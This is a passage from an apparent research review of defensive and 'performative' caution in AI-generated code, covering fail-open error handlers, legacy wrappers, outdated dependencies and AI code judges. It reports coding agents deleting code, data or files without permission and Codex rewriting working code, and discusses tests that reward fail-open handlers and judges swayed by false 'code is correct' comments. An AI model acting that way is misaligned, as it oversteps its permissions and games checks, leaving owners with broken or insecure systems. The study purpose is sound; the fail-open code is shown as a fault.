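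A scanner that analyzes one function at a time cannot detect whether the calling code has already screened the data, so some of the injection findings will be false alarms. These false alarms probably inflate the human counts at least as much as the model counts, since the human functions came from working projects where other code may do the screening.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and none of these models is close to the current frontier. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks that had produced the most issues. The checkers found defects in its code on about two thirds of these tasks and security weaknesses, mainly injection and concurrency faults, on about one third. These rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones because the tasks were not a representative sample, but they show that a much stronger model still makes mistakes at trust boundaries.

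Whole applications show a similar pattern. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites Dora and colleagues' audit of web-application code from five widely used assistants. The audit found faults concentrated in logins, session handling, input validation and the security settings a site sends to browsers.

### What CodeRabbit counted

CodeRabbit's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a sponsored post on Stack Overflow's blog, appears to report the opposite, stating that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors". If that were right, it would be direct evidence that AI code contains more defensive checks.

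CodeRabbit found gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in AI pull requests, and *Our new report* (2025), the company's own summary of the research, confirms that these gaps were missing checks. The Stack Overflow article reverses this finding. It names almost the same kinds of check as the summary but presents them as things the AI code did. It also includes them in a list of alarming problems, where extra error checking would be out of place, and describes the study's 470 pull requests as 470 repositories. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* and ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* both agree with the summary.

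The study compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI involvement with 150 that did not. Those in the AI group averaged 10.83 issues each, compared with 6.45 for the rest. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and security problems were up to 2.74 times as common.

These figures are limited evidence of missing checks. CodeRabbit inferred who had written each pull request and acknowledges that some of the "human" ones may have involved AI. It also counted issues per pull request rather than per line, so larger AI pull requests, like Claude Code's in Kraishan's sample, would have more gaps even if the code were equally careful. The summary also does not establish how many of the missing checks the code needed, and some requested checks, such as a null check on a value that is always present, would be performative caution.

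### Three useless checks and a missing one

A short function can justify both complaints. Suppose a web shop uses this one to show customers their invoices:

```python
def show_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    if user is None:
        return "Please log in"
    if not isinstance(invoice_id, int):
        return "Invalid invoice number"
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        return "Invoice not found"
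    return invoice.text
```

None of the three checks can trigger. The shop's web framework calls this function only for customers who have logged in, so "user" is never missing. The framework has already converted the invoice number to an integer. If the invoice doesn't exist, "load_invoice" raises an exception, so it never returns an empty result.

The function needs a different check before its last line:

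```python
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
        raise PermissionError("not this customer's invoice")
```

If code doesn't check that an invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it, any customer can read other people's invoices by requesting a different invoice number. Programmers call this fault an insecure direct object reference, and CodeRabbit names it as one of the two most prominent security problems in the AI pull requests it examined.

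The measures in these studies would give very different results for the function. If the human version contained only the ownership check, it would have one condition and the model's version would have three, with none in common. The index that Li and colleagues used would be (0 + 3) / 1 − 1 = 2, which ranks the faulty function as more robust than the correct one. The faulty function would also pass a test in which a customer opens their own invoice. It would have one fault in a count of missing checks and three in a count of redundant checks.

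The hedging account, in which the model lacks information about the rest of the program, could explain the missing ownership check as well as the useless checks. The ownership check depends on a rule about who may see what, and that rule doesn't appear in the function. None of these studies tested this explanation.

The age of the models could also explain the difference. Most of the studies that found missing checks used models from 2023 to 2025, while complaints about excessive checks come mainly from people using recent coding agents. Newer models may have moved from too few checks to too many. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are some evidence against a complete reversal, although they come from tasks chosen for their difficulty.

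No study appears to have counted both useless and missing checks in the same code. To do so, researchers would have to find every place where outside data enters a program and determine whether the necessary check comes before the data is used. They would also have to determine whether each existing check could ever trigger, then repeat both steps for comparable human-written code.

ParanoiaEval comes closest, because its agents could both take a needless precaution and leave out a useful one. But leaving one out was not always a mistake, and the benchmark did not separate trust boundaries from the rest of the program. No human programmers did the same tasks, so it also cannot show whether people place checks any better.

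## Error handling that fails open and is seldom tested

A missing ownership check leaves an invoice page open all the time, so a tester who requests someone else's invoice will find the fault. A permission check that allows access whenever an error occurs is harder to find, because it correctly refuses unauthorized users until the service it depends on fails.

### A permission check that allows access on an error

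Suppose a company keeps documents on an internal website, and a separate program, the permission service, decides who may read each one. Before showing a document, the website calls this function:

```python
def may_read(user, document):
    try:
        return permissions.check(user, document)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Permission check failed, continuing")
        return True
```

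The function passes on the service's reply, but if the service times out or sends something unreadable, the function returns True and the website shows the document. The handler looks responsible to a reviewer because it catches the failure, logs it and keeps the site running.

Suppose the website receives a million requests a day and the permission service fails on 0.1% of them. The function then silently grants 1,000 unchecked requests a day. If the service normally refuses 2% of requests and the errors strike at random, about 20 of those 1,000 come from people who should not have had access, and the rest come from people who were entitled to the document.

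Errors often cluster. A rate of 0.1% could also mean one 86-second outage each day, during which every employee can read every document. Or the service might fail on a particular kind of request, so that anyone who sends that kind gets through every time, however low the average rate is. The handler also hides the programmer's mistakes, as the one in the shop's price lookup did. If the programmer misspells "check", all million requests go through unchecked.

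Changing the last line to "return False" makes the function fail closed. *Fail Securely*, a guideline from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends this for functions that decide whether to authorise someone. A security check has three outcomes (allow, refuse and error), and OWASP advises handling errors the same way as refusals.

Another option is to delete the handler:

```python
def may_read(user, document):
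    return permissions.check(user, document)
```

The exception now passes up to the web framework, which typically shows an error page instead of the document. With the same illustrative numbers, the three versions compare as follows:

| On an error, the function | Allowed unchecked per day | Not served per day | What the calling code receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns True | 1,000 | 0 | "allowed" |
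| returns False | 0 | 1,000 | "refused" |
| raises the exception | 0 | 1,000 | notice that the check failed |

Both safe versions turn away 1,000 people, about 980 of whom were entitled to the document. Retrying the check would prevent most of these refusals if the errors are brief and unrelated, since only about one request in a million would fail twice, but it wouldn't help in an outage. The people turned away will also complain, which leads the company to the fault, while the version that returns True can stay broken for a long time because nobody complains about being let in.

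Raising the exception, unlike returning False, lets the calling code distinguish "not allowed" from "could not find out". It also depends less on how the programmer worded the question. In a function called "is_suspended", which returns True for users the company has locked out, returning False on an error would let those users in. If a programmer or model returns False on every error out of habit, the code will therefore fail open in some places. But raising the exception protects the documents only if no function further up the call stack catches it and carries on.

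Tests could even push a model towards the unsafe version. Many test environments have no permission service running, so a test that opens a document there will pass if the function returns True on an error and fail if it returns False or raises the exception. This is the same incentive that comex described for exception handlers in general.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the fault

OWASP also publishes the Top 10, a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications. The 2025 edition added Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions in tenth place. SecurityWeek reported that the category includes failing open and improper error handling. OWASP says some categories differ from those of 2021 mainly because it took a slightly different approach, so the addition doesn't show that such faults have become more common. OWASP counted how many applications had at least one instance of each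 weakness, not how many instances each application contained or who wrote them.

The non-profit MITRE maintains a more detailed catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which numbers each type of software weakness. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the 24 CWE entries that OWASP placed in the new category. Three of them describe the faults in the first version of the permission check.

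The closest match is MITRE's *CWE-636*, Not Failing Securely, also called "failing open". It covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options, such as using the most permissive access rules. MITRE attributes the weakness to a desire to "fail functional" to keep administration and support costs down, which fits the difference in complaints between the versions above.

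MITRE's example is a network switch, a device that sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. It uses a table of which machine is on which connection. When the table overflows, some switches start broadcasting every message to every machine. The network keeps working, but an eavesdropper can read all the traffic. MITRE notes that an attacker can cause the overflow through spoofing. It suggests capping the number of table entries for each connection, so that one connection can fail while the others keep working normally.

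"except Exception" corresponds to MITRE's *CWE-396*, which covers handlers that catch too many kinds of error. A broad handler also catches kinds of error added after the programmer wrote it. If a later version of the permission service raises a new error to signal a suspected break-in, the old handler will treat it like a timeout. MITRE also warns that broad handlers can hide details of an attacker's activity from the people investigating a fault.

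The code examples in that entry show why counting handlers is a poor way to measure performative caution. The good version has three handlers, each of which catches one named kind of error and logs the same message. The bad version has one broad handler. Because the good version is longer and repeats itself, a reader who dislikes clutter might prefer the bad one. The two behave differently only when a fourth kind of error occurs, which the bad version catches and the good version passes to the calling code.

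MITRE's *CWE-390* covers programs that detect an error but do nothing about it. One of its examples is a Java function that reads a file and returns its text. If the read fails, an empty handler catches the exception and the function returns null. According to a comment in the handler, it is there only so that the code will compile. Java's compiler requires a program to catch certain exceptions or declare that it may pass them on, and an empty handler is the quickest way to satisfy it. MITRE added this entry and the one on broad handlers in 2006, long before coding models existed. Human programmers were already writing handlers to get past an automatic check, and models have presumably learned from a good deal of that code.

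MITRE accepts several responses to an error: fix the problem and try again, alert the user and continue, or alert the user and shut down cleanly. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has a stricter rule for Java. *ERR00-J. Do not suppress or ignore checked exceptions* requires a handler to recover, pass the exception on, or raise another that suits the context, so that the program continues only if the conditions it relies on still hold. Logging the error is not enough under that rule. The permission check only logs the error, then continues as if it had confirmed that the user has permission.

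The OWASP category as a whole is too broad to measure performative caution. Besides the three entries above, it includes faults caused by missing checks or handling, such as uncaught exceptions, unchecked return values, division by zero and the use of missing values. A program with no error handling could therefore have as many findings in this category as one that swallows every error.

Even specialists have confused the two kinds. In October 2026, MITRE retired *CWE-391*, Unchecked Error Condition, because analysts were using it for three different faults: an empty handler, a return value that nobody checks, and an exception that nobody catches. The entry is still on OWASP's list of 24, which predates the change. For empty handlers, MITRE now recommends *CWE-1069*, Empty Exception Block, which requires that the handler contain no code at all. A handler that logs a warning and returns True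 doesn't qualify, so a scanner that followed the definition literally would miss exceptions that a model's code swallows after logging a message.

### How often tests run agents' error handling

A test that opens a document under normal conditions never runs the last two lines of the permission check. To run them, a test must make the permission service fail on purpose. If that test also required access to be refused, it would expose the fault. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests run the lines that coding agents add, including error-handling lines.

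They took 4,882 pull requests from AIDev, the collection from which Parris and Kraishan also drew their AI-written code. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) report in *AIDev* that the collection holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code), from 116,211 GitHub repositories and dated no later than 1 August 2025. The three studies therefore cover the same agents and period, and any peculiarity of the collection could affect them all. Codex alone wrote about 80% of the Java pull requests and 72% of the Python ones from which Dipongkor and colleagues selected theirs.

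The coverage figures are based on fewer pull requests than the full sample of 4,882. The researchers had to build each project and run its tests, so they kept only merged pull requests from repositories with at least ten agent-written ones. They could build 10 of the 14 remaining Java repositories and 34 of the 55 Python ones, which left 213 Java pull requests and 1,664 Python ones. These Java projects were smaller and less popular than those in the full sample.

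For each pull request, they ran the project's whole test suite with a tool that records which lines execute. They then calculated the share of the agent's added lines that at least one test had run:

coverage = lines run / (lines run + lines missed)

The count leaves out test files and lines that cannot execute, such as comments. Where the agent had also changed tests, the researchers removed those changes and ran the suite again to separate the effect of the agent's tests from that of the project's existing tests.

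To see which kinds of line the tests missed, Dipongkor and colleagues used a parser, a program that breaks code into nested grammatical parts. They labeled each added line by the smallest part that contained the whole line. In the permission check, this rule labels "try:" and "except Exception:" as Try-Catch, the logging line as a method call, and "return True" as a return. They describe the Try-Catch category as lines inside try/catch blocks, but under their rule it consists mostly of the lines that open those blocks. It would therefore leave out "return True", the line that makes the permission check fail open.

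These are the results for error handling and for some ordinary kinds of line:

| Kind of added line | Java lines | Java, no test ran | Python lines | Python, no test ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-Catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Raising an exception | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% |
| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
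| If | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |

The Java contrast is large, but 86.0% of 43 lines is only 37. A standard 95% interval for that share runs from about 73% to 93%, and even this is too narrow because lines from the same pull request are not independent. Adding the lines that raise exceptions increases the sample to 123 lines. Tests missed 91 of them, or 74%, which is still far above the rate for assignments or conditions.

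The Python data includes plenty of lines, but tests missed most lines of every kind. The share missed was only about seven percentage points higher for Try-Catch than for method calls. Existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests.

Much of this probably has nothing to do with error handling. When a test loads a Python file, the file's top-level imports and function definitions run immediately. Yet tests missed 54.1% of the added definitions and 58.4% of the added imports, which suggests that more than half of the added lines were in files that no test loaded. If that share was about 54% for every kind of line, then in the files that tests did load, they missed roughly 59% of the Try-Catch lines and 20% of the assignments. This crude correction makes the Python results look more like the Java ones, with error handling tested much less than ordinary code.

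Dipongkor and colleagues didn't measure the coverage of human-written pull requests, so their results can't show that agents leave more of their error handling untested than people do. Testing a handler requires simulating a failure, which is extra work whoever wrote the code. The agents studied also date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 may test their work more thoroughly.

The figures also don't show how many of the untested handlers were bad. In Python, tests missed lines that raise exceptions at nearly the same rate as Try-Catch lines, although raising an exception is often the safe thing to do. Some of the missed handlers may deal with failures that cannot happen, so no ordinary test could run them. A coverage report marks all untested handlers the same way, whether they are sound, fail open or are useless.

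An error handler that tests cover can still be wrong, because coverage records only that a line ran. If an agent writes a test that makes the permission service fail and then expects the document to appear, the handler counts as covered, and the test will fail if someone later corrects the handler to deny access.

### What the agents' own tests added

An agent could make up for a project's weak tests by writing its own. Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed code other than tests, 49.6% also changed tests. Dipongkor and colleagues found that, in the pull requests they could run, those test changes raised average coverage of the added lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python.

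A minority of pull requests produced all of this improvement. Coverage rose in 23 of the 64 Java pull requests with test changes and in 136 of the 605 Python ones. In many of the other Java pull requests, coverage could not rise because existing tests already ran every added line. That was true of only 8% of the other Python pull requests, while 74.8% contained new tests that ran no more of the agent's changes than existing tests did.

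Reviewers see new tests, like exception handlers, as a sign of care, but in those Python cases the tests didn't check any of the new code. The researchers don't know why. The agents may have tested neighbouring code instead, or their tests may have needed something that was missing when the researchers ran them. The study recommends giving agents a coverage report before they submit, showing which of their own lines no test has run, and starting with error handling.

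Low coverage may also affect what models learn. If the tests that score models in training run error handlers as rarely as these projects' tests do, a handler that returns True will usually earn the same reward as one that returns False. As in the argument about silent forks, training on tests would then not teach a model to fail closed. However, the tests in AIDev's projects are not the ones that model developers train on, and a training task could include a test that checks whether a handler fails closed.

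### Vulnerabilities on record

Errors that programs ignore or handle permissively cause vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 129 records under CWE-636. The number of distinct flaws is lower because the most recent record is a duplicate, which its publisher withdrew in August 2026. That record describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Its code for handling messages from Mattermost, a workplace chat program, could fail open when a message lacked its channel type.

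Another case involves pam_usb, which lets people log in to a Linux computer with a USB stick or similar device. CVELogic's *CWE-390*, which collects records of ignored errors, includes a pam_usb flaw published in May 2026. Versions before 0.9.1 silently ignored "permission denied" errors when they opened the files that represent input devices such as keyboards. An authentication tool especially needs to handle such errors because they can mean that it could not complete a check.

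Neither flaw can be attributed to AI, because neither record's summary identifies who or what wrote the faulty lines. OpenClaw runs AI models, but that doesn't establish that a model wrote its Mattermost handlers. The clearest case of AI authorship is the block Claude Code added to ArchiveBox that ignored every exception while loading a data file. Liu and colleagues documented it as a code-quality fault and did not report that it created a vulnerability.

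Public records would understate the problem even if they named who wrote the code. MITRE noted in 2008 that people rarely report design faults of this kind, because they are hard to fix, and that most published examples come from mistakes in implementation. Users also have little to report when a handler fails open, because the page still appears to work. To attribute such a vulnerability to a model, an investigator would have to find the commit that introduced the handler, check whether it credits an AI tool, and confirm that the attack depends on the handler. Many developers don't record their use of AI in commits, so the second step will often fail.

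## Compatibility wrappers and workarounds for old software

A code path kept for old software can stay open all the time, whereas an error handler runs only when something fails. When a programmer asks a model to change a function, the model may write a new one and keep the old one behind a compatibility wrapper. The wrapper prevents a breakage if other code still calls the old version, but otherwise it is performative caution.

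### An old login behind a new one

Suppose a website lets people log in with a name and a password, and its owner asks a coding agent to require a one-time code as well. The agent might write this:

```python
def log_in_with_code(name, password, code):
    user = check_password(name, password)
    check_code(user, code)
    return start_session(user)

def log_in(name, password, code=None):
    """Deprecated: kept so that existing callers go on working."""
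    if code is None:
        return start_session(check_password(name, password))
    return log_in_with_code(name, password, code)
```

The function "log_in_with_code" does what the owner asked, but "log_in" still works as before, so a caller can still get a session with only the password. As long as outsiders can reach "log_in", the new requirement gives no protection against a stolen password.

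The old path also needs its own maintenance. If the owner later adds a limit on login attempts to "log_in_with_code", logins without a code will escape the limit unless someone adds it there too. Each independent switch between old and new behaviour can also double the number of combinations to test, so a function with three switches can have eight. Some wrappers try the new code and fall back to the old code on any exception, which hides the error.

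A model could have several reasons to write the wrapper anyway. The agent can search the project for calls to "log_in", but it can't check whether an app already installed on customers' phones still calls it. Human-written libraries often keep old functions for years to give users time to switch, and models learn from those libraries. Tests may also encourage the habit, because deleting the old function breaks any test that calls it. If no test calls it, the tests pass with or without it, so by the argument about silent forks they give the model no reason to remove it. These explanations are inferences from how models learn, and as with other kinds of performative caution, they are hard to tell apart because several of them predict the same code.

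### How often agents keep or break old interfaces

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report a real case of an unneeded wrapper. They studied operational safety, meaning harm that coding agents cause in ordinary use, without an attacker. They searched 68,816 papers from 22 leading publication venues and kept 185 that described relevant failures. They also collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues looked like safety failures, leaving 789, of which human readers confirmed 547. They then sorted the failures into 33 types, and one incident could belong to several.

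In one case, an agent working on a deployment script generated deprecated legacy wrappers instead of updating the existing function. Al Hasan and Biswas class this as architectural degradation, which covers both badly structured code and unwarranted abstraction. They define unwarranted abstraction as over-engineering a trivial task with unnecessary design. Architectural degradation appears in 25 of the 547 incidents (4.6%) and two of the 185 papers. Al Hasan and Biswas don't count wrappers or unwarranted abstraction separately. Code that works only with particular library versions falls under another type, brittle configuration, which appears in three papers and none of the incidents.

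These low counts don't show that the problems are rare. People report incidents when something goes visibly wrong, and the researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. They also excluded bugs that had no operational impact. A leftover wrapper usually breaks nothing, so few users would notice one, and fewer would report it as a safety failure.

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked at the changes themselves. They compared 23,333 patches by agents with 36,991 by people, all from Python projects in AIDev, where a patch is the set of changes to one file. Their program searched for 17 kinds of breaking change, such as removing a public function or altering its inputs, which can stop other people's code from working. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the patches it flagged and agreed with it on 90 and 88 of them.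 The table shows the share of patches with at least one potential breaking change:

| Purpose of the change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Overall, agents broke old interfaces less than half as often as people did. This is consistent with agents tending to add new code beside the old, but their patches may instead have been smaller or further from any public interface. Agents broke interfaces more often than people did when refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and when doing chores such as routine upkeep. So agents preserve old interfaces least in the work that most often requires removing an old function.

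The measure also can't distinguish a needed wrapper from a useless one. The program flags the removal of an unused function but not an agent's choice to keep it, so a low rate could reflect careful work or a lot of leftover code.

### Outdated and unsafe outside components

A model can also tie new code to old software by accident. Most programs use packages that other people wrote, and a model learned about those packages from text that its developers collected months or years earlier. If the model recommends what was current then, the new program starts out with old code.

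Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, measured this with 439,138 prompts. They took 104,782 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and put each to four models in four ways: as it stood, with a request for example code, with a request for one package, and with a request for five. Another 20,010 prompts asked for configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1. Li and Gao's program then looked up each component that the models had recommended:

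| Problem with the recommended component | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Web file or service missing from its address | 13.33–23.27% |
| Web library version with a known vulnerability | 4.58–6.97% |
| Package that its maintainers have deprecated or abandoned | 2.59–4.69% |
| Web domain that nobody currently owns | 1.67–3.35% |
| Package that does not exist | 33.01–52.77% |
| GitHub Actions plugin that does not exist | 70.29–95.95% |

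The largest figures are for components that the models invented, which is a different fault from recommending old ones. The models also often gave only half of a PHP package's two-part name, so some of the missing packages were nearly right. Li and Gao count missing web files as outdated, but a "not found" reply doesn't show whether someone removed the file or the model made up its address.

The rows for vulnerable versions and deprecated packages therefore provide the clearest evidence of outdated recommendations, with rates below 7%. Low rates can still matter at this scale of use. In one case, GPT-4o-mini recommended a version of the popular library axios that has a high-severity vulnerability.

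Li and Gao attribute the problems to old or incomplete training data and to a tendency to fill gaps with plausible answers instead of checking. They have good evidence for the gap-filling. When a prompt explicitly asked for a package, the share of nonexistent Python packages in GPT-4o-mini's answers rose from 8.36% to 37.09%. Their evidence on training data is weaker because it compares only two OpenAI models. The older one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, recommended slightly more deprecated packages and vulnerable versions than GPT-4o-mini, which is consistent with their explanation but not enough to confirm it.

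The models in that study answered from memory, while a current agent can look a package up. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether agents do so. They gave 60 tasks to two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ran each task three times per agent. The prompts asked for a feature without naming a package, so the agents had to choose both the package and its version. Among the runs that used the expected package, Opus declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

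Results differed between tasks mostly because only some gave the agent an easy way to check for the latest version. GitHub Actions has no command that fetches the latest version of a plugin, and all 60 runs there were out of date, typically using version 4 of a plugin that had reached 7.0.1. No run was out of date for JavaScript and Python packages, where the usual installation command finds the latest release. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, the out-of-date rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

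A few of DeepSeek's choices looked more like caution than ignorance. In one run, it found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". The new release was the first under a different numbering scheme, so some hesitation was understandable. In other runs, DeepSeek doubted that real new versions existed because they were newer than anything in its training data.

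Sharma and colleagues count every version except the latest as out of date, even if it has no known flaw, so their rates don't measure vulnerability. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) measured vulnerability in AIDev's pull requests in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. Agents chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 924 of 37,574 package additions and updates (2.46%), compared with 659 of 40,110 (1.64%) for people. A safe version was already available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

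The agents' choices were also harder to repair. Reaching a safe version required moving to a new major version in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the human ones. Major versions often change how a package works, so the owner may have to rewrite code or add a compatibility wrapper to fix the vulnerability. Across all changes, agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

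Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the agents and the people may have been doing different tasks. For example, someone who opens a pull request to repair a vulnerable package will improve the human total. A few pull requests with long lists of packages could also affect the totals substantially. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests in AIDev added a new package.

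### Deprecated interfaces

Code can also call outdated functions in an up-to-date package. When maintainers replace a library function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, which warns programmers to stop using it before they remove it. A model trained on older code may keep calling it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found deprecated calls at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries.

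*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. Much of the code that models learn from must therefore contain old calls, and a model could learn to use them by imitation, even if graders had no preference for backward compatibility.

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models would switch if the prompt told them about the change. They collected 270 updates to Python libraries, all made after the models' training data ended, and asked 11 models to write a program that used each one. When the prompt included only a short description of the update, the models used the new interface at least partly in 74.64% of cases, and only 42.55% of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%.

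Information therefore helped without solving the problem, much as it did in ParanoiaEval. Reliance on old interfaces explains only part of the failure. When a model didn't adopt the update, it used the old interface in 16.4% of cases and left out the required interface in 42.1%. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Old protections that became dangerous

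Code added for protection or compatibility can become a weakness, as two cases involving human programmers show. In the first, a security setting stayed in place while browsers changed. In the second, a new party took control of a script that many websites relied on.

X-XSS-Protection is a header, an instruction that a website sends to the browser along with a page. It controlled a filter against cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a trusted site's page run a hostile script. According to gf.dev's *xss protection headers*, Internet Explorer 8 introduced the header in 2008, Chrome and Safari later adopted it, and security checklists recommended it for years.

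The filter could not reliably distinguish hostile scripts from harmless ones. If it disabled a harmless script that the rest of the page depended on, the page could behave in a way its author never intended. MDN, a standard reference for web developers, warns in *X-XSS-Protection header* that the header can create cross-site scripting vulnerabilities in otherwise safe websites. Website Spec, a guide to web standards, reports that browsers dropped their filters because they did more harm than good, and that no browser reads the header now.

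A model that adds the header today therefore adds a line that does nothing in a current browser but looks like security to a reviewer. According to MDN, the filter can still protect people whose browsers are too old for Content-Security-Policy, the newer header that MDN recommends instead. A value of 0 turns the filter off and 1 turns it on, so code with either setting would pass a checklist that only requires the header to be present.

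A polyfill is code that supplies a feature missing from an old browser, so that a website can use the feature without shutting out people who haven't upgraded. Websites that used polyfill.io had each visitor's browser fetch the script from that domain instead of keeping their own copy, so whoever controlled the domain could change the code on all those sites at once. In 2024, after the domain had changed hands, it served malicious code.

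Modern browsers had little or no use for the script but still requested it. The danger could appear without any change to the websites' own code, so a review of new changes would not have caught it. Keeping a copy of the script on each site's own server would have removed this risk, although the sites would still have had old code to maintain.

Models can recommend components with a similar weakness. Li and Gao found that GPT-4o-mini referred to an expired web domain that had once belonged to a JavaScript package and that anyone could buy. The package still had 433 downloads a week. But their results cover whole categories of component and don't show how often AI tools add polyfill.io or X-XSS-Protection. Those two cases show that such code can become dangerous, but they date from a time when people chose it themselves.

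### The case for keeping old code

Removing compatibility code can immediately harm users. If customers' phones still run an app that calls "log_in" without a code, deleting that function locks them out until they update. Android developers face this problem constantly because their apps have to run on different versions of the system. The benchmark in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) contains 156 tasks in which a model must replace a deprecated call, with explicit instructions to maintain compatibility across Android versions. An app that supports older phones may need both the old call and the new one, with a check that chooses between them.

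*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a compatibility measure that later proved useful. The parse_crontab project used "xrange", a Python 2 function that Python 3 lacks. The human developer defined the old name once for the whole file, while an agent given the same task changed only the places that the task exercised. Later changes to the project relied on the developer's definition, and when the researchers applied them to the agent's version, eight of ten tests failed.

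This comparison is a little unfair to the agent. The people who wrote the later changes knew the old name was available, and they might have written different code if it hadn't been. But maintainers build on what they find, and the agent had no way to know what they would need.

Agents can also do damage by replacing old code too readily. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs because a project instruction file described a different design. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one, the tests could no longer import a type called "Column" because Codex had replaced it. A wrapper under the old name would at least have let the import succeed. Claude Code rewrote no existing code in the same experiment. Al Hasan and Biswas found 134 incidents in which agents deleted code, data or files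 without permission, more than five times as many as they classified as architectural degradation.

A rule that always favours the newest software would treat some sound decisions as faults. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks any package version except the latest, and it corrected 39 of the 42 out-of-date choices that Opus made while the tool was running. Opus had made one of the other three choices deliberately, for compatibility. In another task, both agents usually chose an old version of the programming language Kotlin because the project had to run on Java 7. Vendors' advice against compatibility code has the same problem if a model applies it without checking whether anyone still depends on the old version.

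Whether an agent can tell if old callers still exist depends on where those callers would be. If only the project itself calls a function, the agent can usually find every call, update it and delete the old version, so a wrapper adds nothing. If the function belongs to a published library, or answers requests from apps that customers have installed, the callers are in places the agent can't search. The owner of the login page might be able to tell from the server's records whether anyone still logs in without a code, but an agent that has only the source code would have to ask the owner.

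## Whether reviewers and AI judges prefer code that looks careful

If models learn performative caution from their graders, those graders must give higher scores to code with needless checks or handlers. Researchers have found that AI judges respond to confident comments and that reward models tend to favour long answers. But no published study appears to have tested graders on pairs of programs that differ only in their error handling, so the idea that graders prefer needless checks or handlers is still mostly conjecture.

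Suppose a website calls this function only for products that have at least one rating:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

A model could make the function look more careful by adding a comment that it handles every edge case (an unusual input, such as an empty list). The comment would be false, because an empty list makes the function divide by zero. The model could also make the file longer with unrelated code, or it could add a guard:

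```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return 0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Only the guard is defensive code, and here it is performative caution because the list is never empty. A grader might like the comment or the extra length but not care about the guard. Most experiments on AI judges have tested features like the comment or the extra length.

### Comments, names and unused functions

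In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when code changes in ways that don't affect what it does. They used human-written solutions to beginners' programming-contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and deleted all the comments from the code. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1) then judged, from the problem description and code alone, whether each program was correct.

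The researchers made six changes to the code, one at a time. Four added a comment stating that the code was correct, that an expert wrote it, that a beginner wrote it, or that it did a different task from its real one. The fifth replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings. The sixth, which they called illusory complexity, added a function that the program never used.

The main results cover four of the judges and every language except Go. Averaging them gives these changes in how often the judges accepted a program, in percentage points:

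| Change to the code | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Comment that the code is correct | +15.0 | +15.3 |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | −5.4 | −4.3 |
| Comment that misdescribes the task | −20.9 | −10.6 |
| Random variable names | +2.6 | +6.4 |
| Unused function | −0.9 | +1.3 |

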